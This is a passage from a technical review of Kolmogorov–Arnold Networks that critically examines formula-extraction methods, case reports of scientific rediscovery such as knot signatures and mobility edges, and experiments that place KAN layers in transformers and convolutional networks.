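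Sovrano and colleagues propose choosing each function by how well the entire network performs with it. Their greedy method starts with the most important edge that is still a spline. It tries each of the 25 library functions on that edge, training the whole network for 100 steps each time and recording the error on held-out data. It then restores the network, makes the best replacement permanent and moves to the next edge. This detects functions that fit a curve but cause problems later in the network.

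This procedure takes 2,500 training steps per edge, or 25,000 for ten edges, compared with 200 steps in each ordinary stage of training. Sovrano and colleagues did not give the methods equal total computation, so the extra training may explain part of any improvement.

They applied both extraction methods to KANs with spline edges and to FastKANs, whose edges use Gaussian bumps. The table shows the median test error (mean squared) over different widths, penalty strengths and numbers of pruning rounds, for five of the ten equations:

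| Target | Standard, splines | Greedy, splines | Standard, Gaussians | Greedy, Gaussians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction force, μN | 9.49 | 0.033 | 1.03 | 0.021 |
| Kinetic energy, ½m(u² + v² + w²) | 69.4 | 0.64 | 9.59 | 1.02 |
| Gravitational force | 0.099 | 0.00025 | 0.0011 | 0.00034 |
| Electric field, q/(4πεr²) | 0.00038 | 0.00014 | 0.00033 | 0.00015 |
| Magnetic moment, qh/(4πm) | 0.00022 | 0.00067 | 0.00003 | 0.00049 |

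A greedy version had the lowest median error on seven of the ten equations, and on six of those it was significantly better than standard extraction from splines. The significance tests count the reference setting three times, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. Standard extraction from Gaussian edges had the lowest median error on the other three equations, so changing the basis can sometimes help more than changing the extraction method.

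A network can reach a lower error without recovering the formula. The friction force is just the product of two inputs, and the networks had nodes that could multiply. Since a formula generated the data, the right expression with accurate constants should bring the error close to zero. The best median error in the table was 0.021, so a typical run had either a wrong function somewhere or constants that had not finished training, and it is impossible to tell which from the error alone.

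Sovrano and colleagues also tested a version designed to avoid most of the trial runs. Each edge starts as a weighted mixture of all 25 functions. Training adjusts the weights and gradually removes the least useful functions until five are left, and the greedy method then chooses among those. This version was less reliable. For two of the ten equations, every run at the reference setting failed, possibly because the procedure removed functions before the weights had settled.

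### Building named functions into training

*Symbolic-KAN* (Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues, 2026) replaces splines with a library of functions. Each unit applies a mixture of these functions to a weighted sum of its inputs. Training sharpens the mixture until each unit uses a single function, then refines the constants, so no separate extraction is needed. But the result resembles an MLP in which each node has its own activation function, and a plot of that function no longer shows how the network treats a single input.

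In the simplest test, the target was x², which was also in the library. The network kept a linear unit followed by a squaring unit and reached a relative error of 0.00001. On a harder target, sin(3x)/(1+x²) + 0.4 cos(5x), the trained network used sine, cosine, x² and 1/(1+x²), all of which are relevant, and had a relative error of 0.8%. However, it arranged them in three layers, with sines inside other sines, so its formula approximated the target without recovering the equation.

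The abstract of *Symbolic-KAN* also claims reliable recovery of governing structures in dynamical systems. In the test on a Van der Pol oscillator, a standard model of self-sustaining oscillations, Faroughi and colleagues supplied the form of the equations. The network learned the trajectory, and training estimated three unknown constants.

Bagrow and Bongard keep the spline as a fallback. Each edge in their softly symbolified KAN, or S2KAN, is a sum of named functions, polynomial and Fourier terms, and an ordinary spline. A gate on each term can close completely and remove it. Training balances accuracy against size by minimising

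$$\tfrac12\log(\text{mean squared error})+\beta\,\frac{K\log n}{2n},$$

where n is the number of training examples, K is the expected number of parameters in use, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With n = 800 and β = 1, an extra parameter is worthwhile only if it reduces the mean squared error by about 0.8%. A spline with 15 parameters has to reduce it by about 12%, so training keeps one only where the simpler terms fit noticeably worse.

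The table gives median results on the four real datasets. Fidelity here is the percentage of active curves for which one library function explains at least 99% of the variance, and R² is the share of the variation in the test data that the model explains:

| Dataset | Fidelity, KAN | Fidelity, S2KAN | Parameters, KAN | Parameters, S2KAN | R², KAN | R², S2KAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft-wing noise | 14% | 33% | 450 | 104 | 0.911 | 0.912 |
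| Concrete strength | 26% | 82% | 6,720 | 76 | 0.915 | 0.894 |
| Power-plant output | 13% | 50% | 375 | 37 | 0.932 | 0.937 |
| Superconductor temperature | 3% | 25% | 450 | 61 | 0.696 | 0.682 |

S2KAN produced much smaller networks with little loss of accuracy. The fidelity test favors it, however, because Bagrow and Bongard compare the curves with functions that may also be in the dictionary used for training. They also point out that fidelity is measured on single edges, so a network with a perfect score can still have a cumbersome formula. The typical concrete model kept 61 active edge functions, far fewer than 448 but still too many for a formula to be understood at a glance.

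Simplifying a network can also remove essential behavior with hardly any effect on the usual error measure. Bagrow and Bongard trained models to predict the next state of a simulated ecosystem with three species, whose populations fluctuate chaotically. At β = 1, the median S2KAN needed only one function for each active curve, and the number of parameters fell from 405 to 88. But the one-step error was more than five times that of the standard KAN, and the leading Lyapunov exponent, which measures how quickly nearby trajectories separate, was about zero instead of the true 0.008, so the typical model was no longer chaotic. On another chaotic system, the Ikeda map from optics, the same penalty reduced both size and error, and the median exponent stayed correct.

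### How symbolic regression searches

Symbolic regression programs search over formulas directly. Many use genetic search, including PySR, which Miles Cranmer described in 2023. These programs represent a formula as a tree, with operations at the branches and variables or constants at the tips. They start from a population of simple trees and make random changes, such as replacing a sine with an exponential or exchanging parts of two formulas. They then fit the constants and keep short formulas with low error. The search is not guaranteed to find the best formula, and it becomes difficult for long ones because the number of possible trees grows exponentially with length.

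AI Feynman, by Silviu-Marian Udrescu and KAN co-author Max Tegmark, first tries to divide the problem. It trains an ordinary neural network on the data and uses it to test for structure, such as whether the function depends only on the difference between two inputs. For exp(sin(πx) + y²), it could find that the function is a product of one factor that depends on x and another that depends on y, which leaves two short formulas to search for instead of one long one. The KAN-SR framework uses KANs within a similar divide-and-conquer search.

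SRBench, published in 2021, provides common tests for symbolic regression programs. Where the true formula is known, a result counts as recovered if, after simplification, it differs from the true formula only by an added constant or a constant factor. Under this rule, the tanh form of velocity addition would count if the software recognised the two forms as equivalent.

A fair comparison between KANs and these programs would use the same data, library and computing time, and would report how many formulas each recovered exactly and how long the formulas were. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Sovrano and colleagues provide one. Sovrano and colleagues took their equations from SRBench but compared only KAN methods with each other. Liu and colleagues agree that symbolic regression would be a reasonable choice for exp(sin(πx) + y²), but they don't report how it performs. Hou and colleagues conclude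 that KANs do best in symbolic regression, but they were comparing KANs with MLPs. These studies therefore give no reason to expect a KAN to recover a formula more often, or faster, than PySR or AI Feynman.

### Whether KANs fail more informatively

Liu and colleagues argue that symbolic regression is brittle and hard to debug because it either succeeds or fails, with nothing useful in between. They say a KAN improves gradually during training, and its user can inspect the curves, change a function and train again. They concede that a KAN is unlikely to return the right answer immediately, but say it "will always return something useful".

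A KAN can reveal some of a formula's structure even when its library lacks a function the formula needs. For example, if the target is tanh(5(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + x₃⁴ − 1)) and the library lacks tanh, the KAN can still show that the three inputs enter in the same way and that the output switches abruptly when the sum of their transformed values passes a threshold. A physicist might learn more from that than from an awkward formula that imitates the switch with other functions. The user can also look at the curves before choosing the library's functions, whereas symbolic regression requires that choice at the start.

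But Liu and colleagues describe symbolic regression too harshly. PySR returns the best formula it has found at each length, so a run that misses the full formula may still find the main term or show which variables matter. Users can also change the library and run it again.

The claim that a KAN always returns something useful is also too strong. In Bagrow and Bongard's sin(x)/x example, the predictions were accurate but the curves showed no sign of the sine or the division. For interpretation, a short formula with a visible error would have been more useful. A KAN's failure is informative when training has found roughly the right structure and only the functions remain to be identified, but the plots can look just as orderly when the structure is wrong.

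The two methods can also be combined. Once a KAN has separated a problem into one-variable curves, a user can run symbolic regression on each curve, which is a much smaller search than running it on the whole problem. The result still depends on whether the KAN found a sensible decomposition.

Liu and colleagues support their argument mainly with accounts of hypothetical users, including one who looks for a formula in the physics of electron localisation. A real test would give some people the plots from unsuccessful KAN extractions and others the formulas from unsuccessful symbolic regression runs, then measure which group found the true equation more often.

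## Case reports of scientific discovery

A recovery test uses a formula the tester already knows, but a scientist who uses a KAN in research hopes to find an unknown one. Four questions help judge a report of such a discovery. Was the result new? How much did people supply, for example by choosing the variables, the network's shape or the functions on its edges? Would a simpler method have found the same result? Has anyone confirmed the result independently, by a proof, an experiment or new data?

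Rediscovering a known law is a reasonable but easy first test of a tool, because researchers who know the answer also know which variables to include, which runs to keep and when to stop simplifying. They may help the network a good deal without noticing.

### Knot signatures

In mathematics a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, and an invariant is a quantity that stays the same however one deforms the loop without cutting it. Some invariants, such as the signature σ, come from algebra, and others come from the geometry of the space around the knot. To calculate the signature, one takes a surface whose edge is the knot, records in a symmetric matrix how loops on the surface link with each other, and subtracts the number of negative eigenvalues from the number of positive ones. The result is always even.

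Davies and colleagues (2021), a Google DeepMind team working with mathematicians, trained an MLP to predict the signature from other invariants, mostly geometric ones. They then measured how sensitive the predictions were to each input. Three numbers stood out, and all three describe a tube around the knot. The tube's surface is geometrically flat, so one can cut it open into a parallelogram. One side is a real number λ, the longitudinal translation, and the other is a complex number μ, the meridional translation, with real part μᵣ and imaginary part μᵢ. The mathematicians combined them into a quantity called the slope,

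$$\text{slope}=\mathrm{Re}\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\mu}\right)=\frac{\lambda\mu_r}{\mu_r^2+\mu_i^2},$$

and proved a bound on how far 2σ can be from it. If λ = 20 and μ = 1 + 2i, for example, the slope is 20/5 = 4, so one would expect a signature near 2. This is a strong case of discovery, because the theorem was new and a proof confirmed it. But the network only pointed out which variables mattered, people did the rest, and the network was an ordinary MLP.

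Liu and colleagues gave the same task to a [17,1,14] KAN, with 17 invariants as inputs and 14 possible signatures as outputs. It classified 81.6% of the test knots correctly, compared with 78.0% for DeepMind's MLP, which had about 300,000 parameters. The KAN has 31 edges with six spline coefficients each, for a total of 186, which Liu and colleagues round to 200. Yu and colleagues' fuller counting method, which includes scale factors and constants, gives 294.

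The Shi Lab at Georgia Tech later found that an MLP with only 60 parameters reaches 80% accuracy, which undercuts the difference in size that had seemed to be strong evidence for KANs. Liu and colleagues added this unpublished result to their paper. The task is evidently easy enough for a tiny network of either kind. The KAN is still 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the small MLP, but it has three to five times as many parameters.

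The KAN also made it easy to see which inputs mattered, because the software draws weak edges faintly. A [3,1,14] KAN that received only μᵣ, μᵢ and λ still reached 78.2% accuracy. According to Liu and colleagues, the DeepMind team had found μᵢ to be the most important variable, whereas their own KAN relied mostly on μᵣ. When they trained on one variable at a time to check this, μᵣ gave 65.0% accuracy and μᵢ gave 43.8%. The slope formula supports their finding, because changing the sign of μᵣ changes the sign of the slope, but changing the sign of μᵢ has no effect. A model given only μᵢ therefore can't distinguish positive signatures from negative ones.

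### Six formulas for the signature

Liu and colleagues then extracted formulas from KANs of several shapes and compared them with the slope. In this table, agreement is the squared correlation between each formula and the slope:

| Formula | Origin | What it looks like | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mathematicians | The slope, with no fitted constants | 83.1% | 1 |
| B | [3,1] KAN | A sine, an absolute value and an exponential | 62.6% | 0.897 |
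| C | [3,1,1] KAN | A tangent with exponentials inside it | 71.9% | 0.934 |
| D | [3,2,1] KAN | Nested exponentials, tangents and a sine, with about two dozen constants | 84.0% | 0.997 |
| E | [3,2,1] KAN, refitted as a ratio of polynomials | One fraction with four constants | 82.8% | 0.997 |
| F | One [3,1] KAN divided by another | One fraction that leaves out μᵢ | 77.8% | 0.977 |

Formula D is the most accurate and the hardest to read. Its values are almost perfectly correlated with the slope, so the KAN had learned essentially the right function, but nobody would recognise λμᵣ/(μᵣ² + μᵢ²) in it. Formula E is much clearer. Dividing its top and bottom by 4.76 gives

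$$\frac{\lambda\mu_r}{1.27\,\mu_r^2+0.74\,\mu_i^2+0.65\,\mu_i}.$$

It resembles the slope because Liu and colleagues assumed that the answer was a ratio of polynomials, already knowing that the mathematicians' formula was one. For F they supplied the division themselves, training separate KANs for the numerator and denominator. μᵢ dropped out of the KANs without their intervention, which made the formula simpler but about five points less accurate. Someone without the slope for comparison would have had little reason to try a fraction and would probably have stopped at D.

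### Searching for relations without a target

DeepMind's researchers had decided in advance to predict the signature. With 18 variables there are 2¹⁸ − 2 = 262,142 ways to choose which ones to predict from the rest, so Liu and colleagues also tried a search that makes no such choice. As in their six-variable test, they trained KANs, here of shape [18,1,1], to tell real rows from shuffled ones. They fixed the last edge function as a narrow Gaussian with its peak at zero. To recognise real knots, the network then has to find curves that satisfy

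$$g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2)+\dots+g_{18}(x_{18})\approx 0.$$

The results from 200 networks, trained with 100 random seeds at each of two penalty strengths, fell into three groups. One group linked the signature to μᵣ and λ. This shape of network can't express the slope formula exactly, because μᵣ and μᵢ are added inside the denominator, so at best it could identify the variables involved.

Another group linked the length of the shortest closed path in the space around the knot to the injectivity radius, a second measure of that path. A scatter plot suggested that the length is at most twice the radius, a bound mathematicians already knew.

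The remaining group produced three logarithmic curves, which Liu and colleagues translate into V = μᵣλ, where V is the volume of the cusp, the region inside the tube. They describe this relation as true by definition, but it seems to use the real part of μ where it should use the imaginary part. The cusp's volume is half the area of the tube's surface, and a parallelogram with sides λ and μ has area λ|μᵢ|. The error may be only in a label, but they call this result "probably reliable".

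All three relations were already known, and Liu and colleagues say that they had "not discovered anything new yet". They expect deeper KANs to find more complicated relations if any exist.

### Mobility edges

The physics example concerns Anderson localisation. In a perfect crystal an electron's wave spreads through the whole material, but disorder can confine the wave to a small region, and the material then stops conducting. In three dimensions, a critical energy called the mobility edge separates the confined states from the extended ones. Some one-dimensional models also have a mobility edge if the potential varies in a regular pattern that never exactly repeats, and theorists have derived exact formulas for the edge in several of these models.

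Liu and colleagues simulated three such models and trained KANs to classify each quantum state as localised or extended. Setting the formula inside the classifier to zero then produces an equation that describes the mobility edge. In their account, an imaginary PhD student named Alice inspects the curves and decides which functions to impose. In the mosaic model, for instance, she assumes that the strength λ of the potential enters linearly, so the KAN has to learn only one curve, the dependence on energy.

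For the generalised Aubry–André model, the theoretical edge is αE + 2λ − 2 = 0, where E is energy and α controls the shape of the potential. Alice notices that almost all the curves look like lines or parabolas and limits the library to those two functions. The resulting formula classifies 99.0% of the states correctly. Dividing it by 21.06, so that αE has a coefficient of 1, gives

$$\alpha E+2.14\lambda-2.59+0.17\alpha^2+0.07E^2+0.04\alpha+0.03E=0.$$

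Liu and colleagues suggest that Alice could get close to the true answer by crossing out the small terms and rounding the rest to small integers. Dropping the small terms leaves αE + 2.14λ − 2.59 = 0, which rounds to αE + 2λ − 3 = 0. The structure is right, but the constant should be 2 instead of 3, and Alice would need to know the theory to choose it.

The modified Aubry–André model is harder. Its edge is

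$$E+e^{p}-\lambda\cosh p=0,$$

where p controls how quickly the coupling between sites weakens with distance. A [4,2,1,1] KAN reaches only about 75%. Alice switches to a [4,3,1,1] KAN, which reaches 98.4%, and then prunes it back to [4,2,1,1] while keeping 97.7%. The smaller shape was therefore adequate from the start, and the first attempt failed in training. From here the formula depends on what Alice imposes:

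| Formula | Choices imposed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | None | 98.6% |
| Automatic, before pruning | None beyond the library | 97.1% |
| Automatic, after pruning | A smaller network | 97.7% |
| Partly manual | Lines or parabolas on edges that do not depend on p | 97.7% |
| Manual, with cosh | The same, and cosh on edges that depend on p | 96.6% |
| Manual, simplest | The same, and parabolas on edges that depend on p | 95.4% |

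Even the theoretical formula disagrees with 1.4% of the labels, so Alice can't tell that she has finished by seeing the loss fall to machine precision. Accuracy is also a poor guide to the right function. Imposing cosh, which appears in the theory, lowers accuracy from 97.7% to 96.6%. Cosh scores 1.2 points higher than a parabola, but someone who selected purely by accuracy would have rejected both.

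The simplest formula is still far from the theoretical one. Besides the energy term, it contains three squared expressions, one with another square inside it. Dividing it by 7.25 gives

$$E=1.22\,(0.83\lambda+1)^2+0.56\,(p+0.04)^2-1.75\,\big[(0.3p+1)^2-0.71\lambda-0.86\big]^2-1.42.$$

For λ = 1 and p = 1, the theory predicts an edge at E ≈ −1.18, but this formula gives about 3.2. Such a large gap suggests that the KAN's variables were on a different scale, and a physicist would have to resolve the discrepancy before using the result.

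The localisation study found nothing new, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that theorists can derive at least the mosaic edge in other ways. The study is best read as a demonstration of how a person might work with a KAN. Much of the argument depends on Alice's choices, but the people who wrote those choices knew all three formulas, so the story is not evidence of what a real student would have chosen.

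### The tools of KAN 2.0

The follow-up paper *KAN 2.0* (August 2024) calls the original paper's idea of interpretability "somewhat narrow" because it amounts almost entirely to extracting formulas. In chemistry or biology, a short formula may not exist, and it can be enough to know which variables matter and which of them act together.

It also adds nodes that multiply. The original KAN has to build xy from parabolas, whereas the new one uses a single multiplication node with straight-line edges, so the product is easy to see. *Inductive Biases in Field-Level Cosmological Inference from Galaxy Catalogs* (2026) uses KANs with such nodes to analyse galaxy catalogues.

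A compiler turns a known formula into a KAN. It breaks the formula into a tree of operations, assigns the one-variable functions to edges, and adds edges that pass values on unchanged until every variable starts at the input layer. The compiler handled all 120 equations in the Feynman dataset. A scientist can compile an approximate law, add spare nodes, and train the network on data to look for corrections.

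*KAN 2.0* identifies important variables with an attribution score instead of the norm. The score starts at 1 for the output and is passed backwards through the network. Each edge receives the score of the node it enters, multiplied by the ratio of the edge's standard deviation to the node's. An edge that varies a lot but has little effect on the output therefore scores low. For (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)², the norm gave x₃ and x₄ more importance than the other two variables, while the attribution score is correctly equal for all four.

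Another tool tests whether variables act separately. If f(x,y) = g(x) + h(y), then the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂x∂y is zero everywhere, and taking logarithms first extends the test to products. The tool needs only the network's outputs and derivatives, so it works on MLPs too. On two test functions, it found the correct structure in both KANs and MLPs once they had trained long enough, so a KAN may not be necessary for this kind of insight.

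### Rediscoveries in physics

*KAN 2.0* applies the tools to problems with known answers. One problem is to find conserved quantities of a two-dimensional oscillator, such as a weight on springs. The researchers supplied the equations of motion and trained a KAN to find a function that stays constant as the oscillator moves. Three random seeds gave three correct results, the energy in each direction and the angular momentum. The network's structure already suited these answers, because it had two multiplication nodes and each quantity is made of exactly two products, as in xpᵧ − ypₓ for angular momentum.

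Two other examples involve Lagrangians, functions of position and velocity from which physicists derive equations of motion. For a pendulum, the researchers compiled the usual kinetic energy formula into the network, and training correctly added a cosine for the potential energy. For a particle moving near the speed of light, they expected the velocity term to be an inverse square root, (1 − v²)^(−1/2), but a plain square root fitted slightly better. They attribute this to imperfect training and argue that a physicist would choose the inverse square root, since kinetic energy must grow without limit as v approaches the speed of light.

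That argument is doubtful. In the textbook relativistic Lagrangian, the velocity term is −(1 − v²)^(1/2), which differs from the kinetic energy and stays finite. A physicist who remembered this would have accepted the KAN's first choice. The right function depends on the Lagrangian behind the training data, so prior knowledge did not identify it as easily as the example implies.

A KAN did worse than an MLP at finding a change of coordinates that simplifies the description of a black hole. An MLP had already rediscovered this coordinate change in earlier work. The KAN had one input and one output, so it was a single spline. The MLP's loss fell to 10⁻⁸, but the KAN's loss stalled at 10⁻³ because its curve switched to minus the correct solution partway along. Both signs satisfy the equation, but the jump between them does not, and only about one seed in three avoided the jump. The researchers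 then trained a KAN to copy the MLP and refined its grid to 1,000 intervals, which reduced the loss to 10⁻¹⁵.

The most informative example is about elastic materials. The task was to predict stress from a table F of nine numbers that describe a deformation. For one component of the stress, the correct law is

$$P_{11}=0.42\,(r^2-1)+0.28\log(\det F),$$

where r² is the sum of the squares of the three numbers in the first row of F.

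When training started from a compiled linear law, the loss fell only from 0.01 to 0.006. The researchers then assumed that the determinant, det F, was important and added it as an input. The loss fell to 0.0002, and extraction returned the correct formula. The researchers had therefore supplied what was probably the hardest part of the law to discover, since the determinant is a sum of six products of three numbers each.

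For another component, P₁₂, the network stayed close to the linear law when given the same starting point and produced a wrong formula, with a loss of 0.007. When it started from random values, it found the right formula, with a loss of 6 × 10⁻⁹. The losses differ by a factor of about a million, so a user who did not know the answer could have told which run to trust. With noisy real measurements, the difference would rarely be so clear. *KAN 2.0* acknowledges that prior knowledge skews these rediscoveries and presents the ease of testing guesses as the real benefit.

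Later work on elastic materials builds physical assumptions into the network itself. In *Can KAN CANs?*, Thakolkaran, Guo and colleagues (2025) propose input-convex KANs for materials that spring back after large deformations. These networks can represent only convex functions, which never curve downwards. This may rule out unrealistic predictions, but it also means that the convexity of the result is assumed rather than discovered.

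### Thermoelectric materials

Thermoelectric materials turn heat into electricity. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Thermoelectric Materials Design with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Fronzi, Stampfl and colleagues (2025) predicted these materials' Seebeck coefficient (the voltage a material produces per degree of temperature difference) and band gap (the energy an electron needs to start conducting). The 15,000 examples came from quantum-mechanical calculations, not laboratory measurements.

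| Measure | KAN | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Band gap, R² | 0.968 | 0.956 |
| Band gap, mean absolute error (eV) | 0.094 | 0.087 |
| Seebeck coefficient, R² | 0.851 | 0.895 |
| Parameters | about 50,000 | about 25,000 |
| Training time | about 8 hours | minutes |

The MLP was better on the Seebeck coefficient, and which model was better on the band gap depends on which of the two measures is used. The KAN's published RMSE of 69 for the Seebeck coefficient is lower than the MLP's 74, but the KAN's mean squared error of 7,085 implies an RMSE of 84.

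The argument for the KAN therefore rests on its formulas. For the band gap, Fronzi and colleagues keep two hidden nodes and arrive at cos S + sin S. This formula is less compact than it looks, because S is a weighted sum of 32 one-variable functions, 16 of the input x₃₉ and 16 of the input x₆₈. These inputs are two of the 128 numbers that Crystalformer, a separate neural network, computes to describe each crystal. They have no stated physical meaning, and retraining Crystalformer could change what they represent.

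Fronzi and colleagues plot the formulas as heatmaps and see the Seebeck coefficient rise, as expected, when a smaller band gap coincides with more charge carriers. But the axes of the Seebeck heatmap are x₃₉ and x₈₃, so a reader can't find the band gap or the number of charge carriers on it. Fronzi and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden nodes may not correspond to unique physical mechanisms and recommend looking for physically meaningful inputs in future. Until such inputs are found, a chemist can't turn the formula into a testable prediction such as "replacing this element will raise the voltage".

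### Learned dynamics

*Holomorphic Neural ODEs with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Interpretable Discovery of Complex Dynamics* (Karn and Kumar, 2026) uses a KAN whose inputs have a clear meaning. The KAN learns the velocity of a point z = x + iy in the complex plane for six systems, such as z² + c and sin z + c. Training penalises violations of the Cauchy–Riemann equations, which a function must satisfy to have a complex derivative. The [2,5,2] KAN has 280 parameters, compared with 4,482 for the MLP.

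Karn and Kumar report that the KAN identified the governing family in all six cases. They fitted each edge with one of eight functions: a constant, x, x², x³, sine, cosine, eˣ and xeˣ. This short list included every family in the test. They counted sine and cosine as the same family and did not require a complete equation. For example, z² has the real part x² − y² and the imaginary part 2xy. Finding parabolas on the main edges is enough to label the system quadratic, but not to recover these two expressions.

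The conditions were also favourable. The networks trained on exact velocities at random points, whereas an experimenter would usually have to estimate velocities from observed motion. All the runs used one random seed, although extraction can depend heavily on the seed.

The MLP was more accurate on all six systems. On z² + c its mean squared error was 0.002, against 0.080 for the KAN. Karn and Kumar stress that the KAN is more robust to noise, since 10% noise raised its error by 4% but multiplied the MLP's by 15.2. If those changes applied to the errors for z² + c, the KAN's error would be about 0.083 and the MLP's 0.030, so the MLP would still be more accurate. The comparison also leaves out symbolic regression, the obvious alternative for someone who wants an equation.

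### The effect of unpublished failures

The researchers already knew the answers in the knot, localisation, *KAN 2.0* and dynamics studies. The thermoelectric formulas may be new, but a laboratory could not easily check anything in them. So none of these cases provides the strongest evidence for KANs as tools of discovery, which would be a new result that someone else later confirmed.

A single honest success proves that a KAN can lead to a formula, but even many successes would not show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many attempts failed. Suppose 200 groups try KANs on their data, ten obtain a sensible formula, and only those ten publish. Readers would see ten successes out of ten from a method that worked 5% of the time.

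Some reports include part of that count. Liu and colleagues state that they trained 200 networks in the unsupervised knot experiment and describe how the results grouped. The black-hole example includes a rough success rate across seeds. Most of the extractions come without such a figure, so it is unclear whether the published formula was typical or the best of many.

A better study would begin with a batch of unsolved problems. Before training, the researchers would fix the inputs, the function library and the rule for choosing a formula. They would run a KAN and a symbolic regression program such as PySR on the same data and publish every formula that either method returned. Other scientists could then test the formulas on new measurements, giving failures and successes equal weight.

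## Substitution experiments in transformers, convolutional and graph networks

In a substitution experiment, researchers replace some of the MLPs or weights in a large, working architecture with KAN layers, whereas in the case reports the KAN was the whole model. This tests the hope in the April 2024 abstract that KANs could improve deep-learning models that rely on MLPs. Most of these experiments measure accuracy and speed, and few examine whether a person can read the resulting functions.

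### Where the KAN layers go

A transformer holds a list of numbers for each position in a sequence, such as a word of text or a patch of an image. In each of its blocks, an attention step moves information between positions, and a feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. The feed-forward layer is normally an MLP with one wide hidden layer, and substitution experiments usually replace this MLP with a KAN.

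A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across an image. At each place it multiplies every pixel under the kernel by the matching weight and adds the products. In a KAN convolution each kernel entry is a function, so the output at position (i, j) is

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{l}\phi_{kl}(a_{i+k,\,j+l}),$$

where a is the brightness of a pixel. A three-by-three kernel has nine functions, however large the image. Bodner, Tepsich and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, point out that one such kernel can apply a threshold and a weighted sum in a single pass. If the central function is max(0, x − 1), a central pixel of brightness 0.8 adds nothing and one of brightness 1.5 adds 0.5, while the other eight pixels can still have ordinary weights.

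Graph networks work on data such as molecules, where the nodes are atoms and the links are bonds. In a simple version, each node adds its neighbours' numbers to its own, and an MLP turns the total into the node's new values. A KAN can replace this MLP. If a node holds 1 and its neighbours hold 2 and 3, the KAN's edge functions receive the total, 6. Their curves describe the response to that total and can't show which neighbour was responsible.

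### The Kolmogorov–Arnold Transformer

Putting spline KANs directly into a vision transformer works badly. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Kolmogorov–Arnold Transformer*, compare this with their own design, the Kolmogorov–Arnold Transformer (KAT), on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. ViT is the standard vision transformer, and DeiT is the same architecture with an improved training recipe. The table shows accuracy in percent:

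| Size | ViT | DeiT | ViT with spline KANs | KAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 72.7 | 72.2 | 64.9 | 74.6 |
| Small | 78.8 | 79.8 | 62.9 | 81.2 |
| Base | 79.1 | 81.8 | training failed | 82.3 |

ViT, DeiT and KAT have the same number of parameters at each size: 5.7, 22.1 and 86.6 million. The spline versions have more than twice as many.

KAT uses grouped rational functions and starting weights that keep the signal's variance constant from layer to layer. If each of 24 layers doubled the variance, it would grow about 17 million times overall. Yang and Wang therefore fit the rational functions to known curves before training, using 1,000 points between −3 and 3. They then estimate how much each curve changes the size of a typical input and scale the random weights to compensate.

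The starting values matter more than the grouping or the rational functions. Yang and Wang trained the tiny model with different combinations:

| Functions | Shared in groups | Starting values | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splines | No | Default | 64.9% | 43 hours |
| Splines | Yes | Default | 62.2% | 20 hours |
| Splines | Yes | Variance-preserving | 73.0% | 20 hours |
| Rational | Yes | Default | 53.2% | 12 hours |
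| Rational | Yes | Variance-preserving | 74.6% | 12 hours |
| Rational | No | Variance-preserving | 74.8% | 38 hours |

Better initialization added 10.8 points with grouped splines, and switching from splines to rational functions then added 1.6. Poor initialization therefore caused much of the early failure of KANs in transformers.

DeiT is the fairest baseline for KAT, because KAT mainly follows DeiT's training recipe. KAT's lead over DeiT is 2.4 points for the tiny model, 1.4 for the small and 0.5 for the base. (The paper's text gives 2.4 for the small model, but that is the lead over ViT.) The lead also shrinks as the models get larger when the trained networks are used as the starting point for other tasks. In labelling every pixel of a scene, KAT scored 46.1 against 43.5 for the small DeiT, but 47.4 against 47.2 for the larger one. In locating objects, its lead over a comparable transformer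 fell from 3.0 points to 1.4.

Some of KAT's lead may come not from KANs but from the special initialization of its attention layers, which makes them resemble those of trained transformers. The ablations do not include an MLP transformer with the same initialization. The results also do not show how much accuracy varies between runs. When Yang and Wang replaced GELU with SiLU in the tiny ViT, accuracy fell by 2.9 points, more than KAT's lead over either baseline, although the two functions have very similar shapes.

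Raffel and Chen retrained KAT with their faster code and reached accuracies of 74.6%, 81.4% and 82.2%, which confirms the KAT results. They report the same ViT and DeiT accuracies as Yang and Wang, so they probably did not retrain those baselines. At the speeds they measured on an H200 graphics card, 300 passes through ImageNet would take about 50 days for the original tiny KAT, 17 hours for the faster version and 12 hours for ViT. They describe the remaining speed gap as about 25%, but by their figures the faster KAT processes 27% to 30% fewer images per second than ViT.

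### How much of a KAN remains

Because functions are shared, the small KAT has only 192 separate ones in its feed-forward layers, whereas a full KAN of the same shape would have about 14 million. The eight functions before each weight matrix also have the same numerator, so all 192 have only 912 coefficients in total, out of the model's 22.1 million parameters.

Yang and Wang describe their layer as "a specialized MLP". Its functions start as straight lines and Swish curves, which make it almost an ordinary MLP, so they can copy the weights of a trained ViT into a KAT and continue training. This raised accuracy to 75.7%, 82.0% and 82.8%, though these models benefited from the ViT's earlier training as well as their own.

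The number of groups hardly affects accuracy. The tiny model reached 74.2% with two groups and 74.6% with either eight or 32. Removing sharing entirely added only 0.2 points to the eight-group result. An ordinary MLP with a learned rational activation function reached 73.6%, compared with 72.7% for GELU. KAT's results are evidence that learned activation functions can help a vision transformer. They give little support to the idea that each connection needs its own function, which is consistent with Yu and colleagues' findings on MLPs with spline activations.

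### Convolutional networks

Bodner and colleagues tested KAN convolutions on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. In the networks below, an MLP follows the convolutions, and the KAN versions use G = 10:

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, small | 1,540 | 87.10% | 0.23 |
| KAN, small | 5,310 | 87.43% | 1.17 |
| Standard, medium | 3,020 | 88.34% | 0.21 |
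| KAN, medium | 9,940 | 88.99% | 1.64 |
| Standard, large | 26,620 | 89.44% | 0.21 |
| KAN, large | 33,540 | 89.15% | 1.65 |
| Standard, medium with more convolutions | 6,930 | 89.56% | 0.21 |

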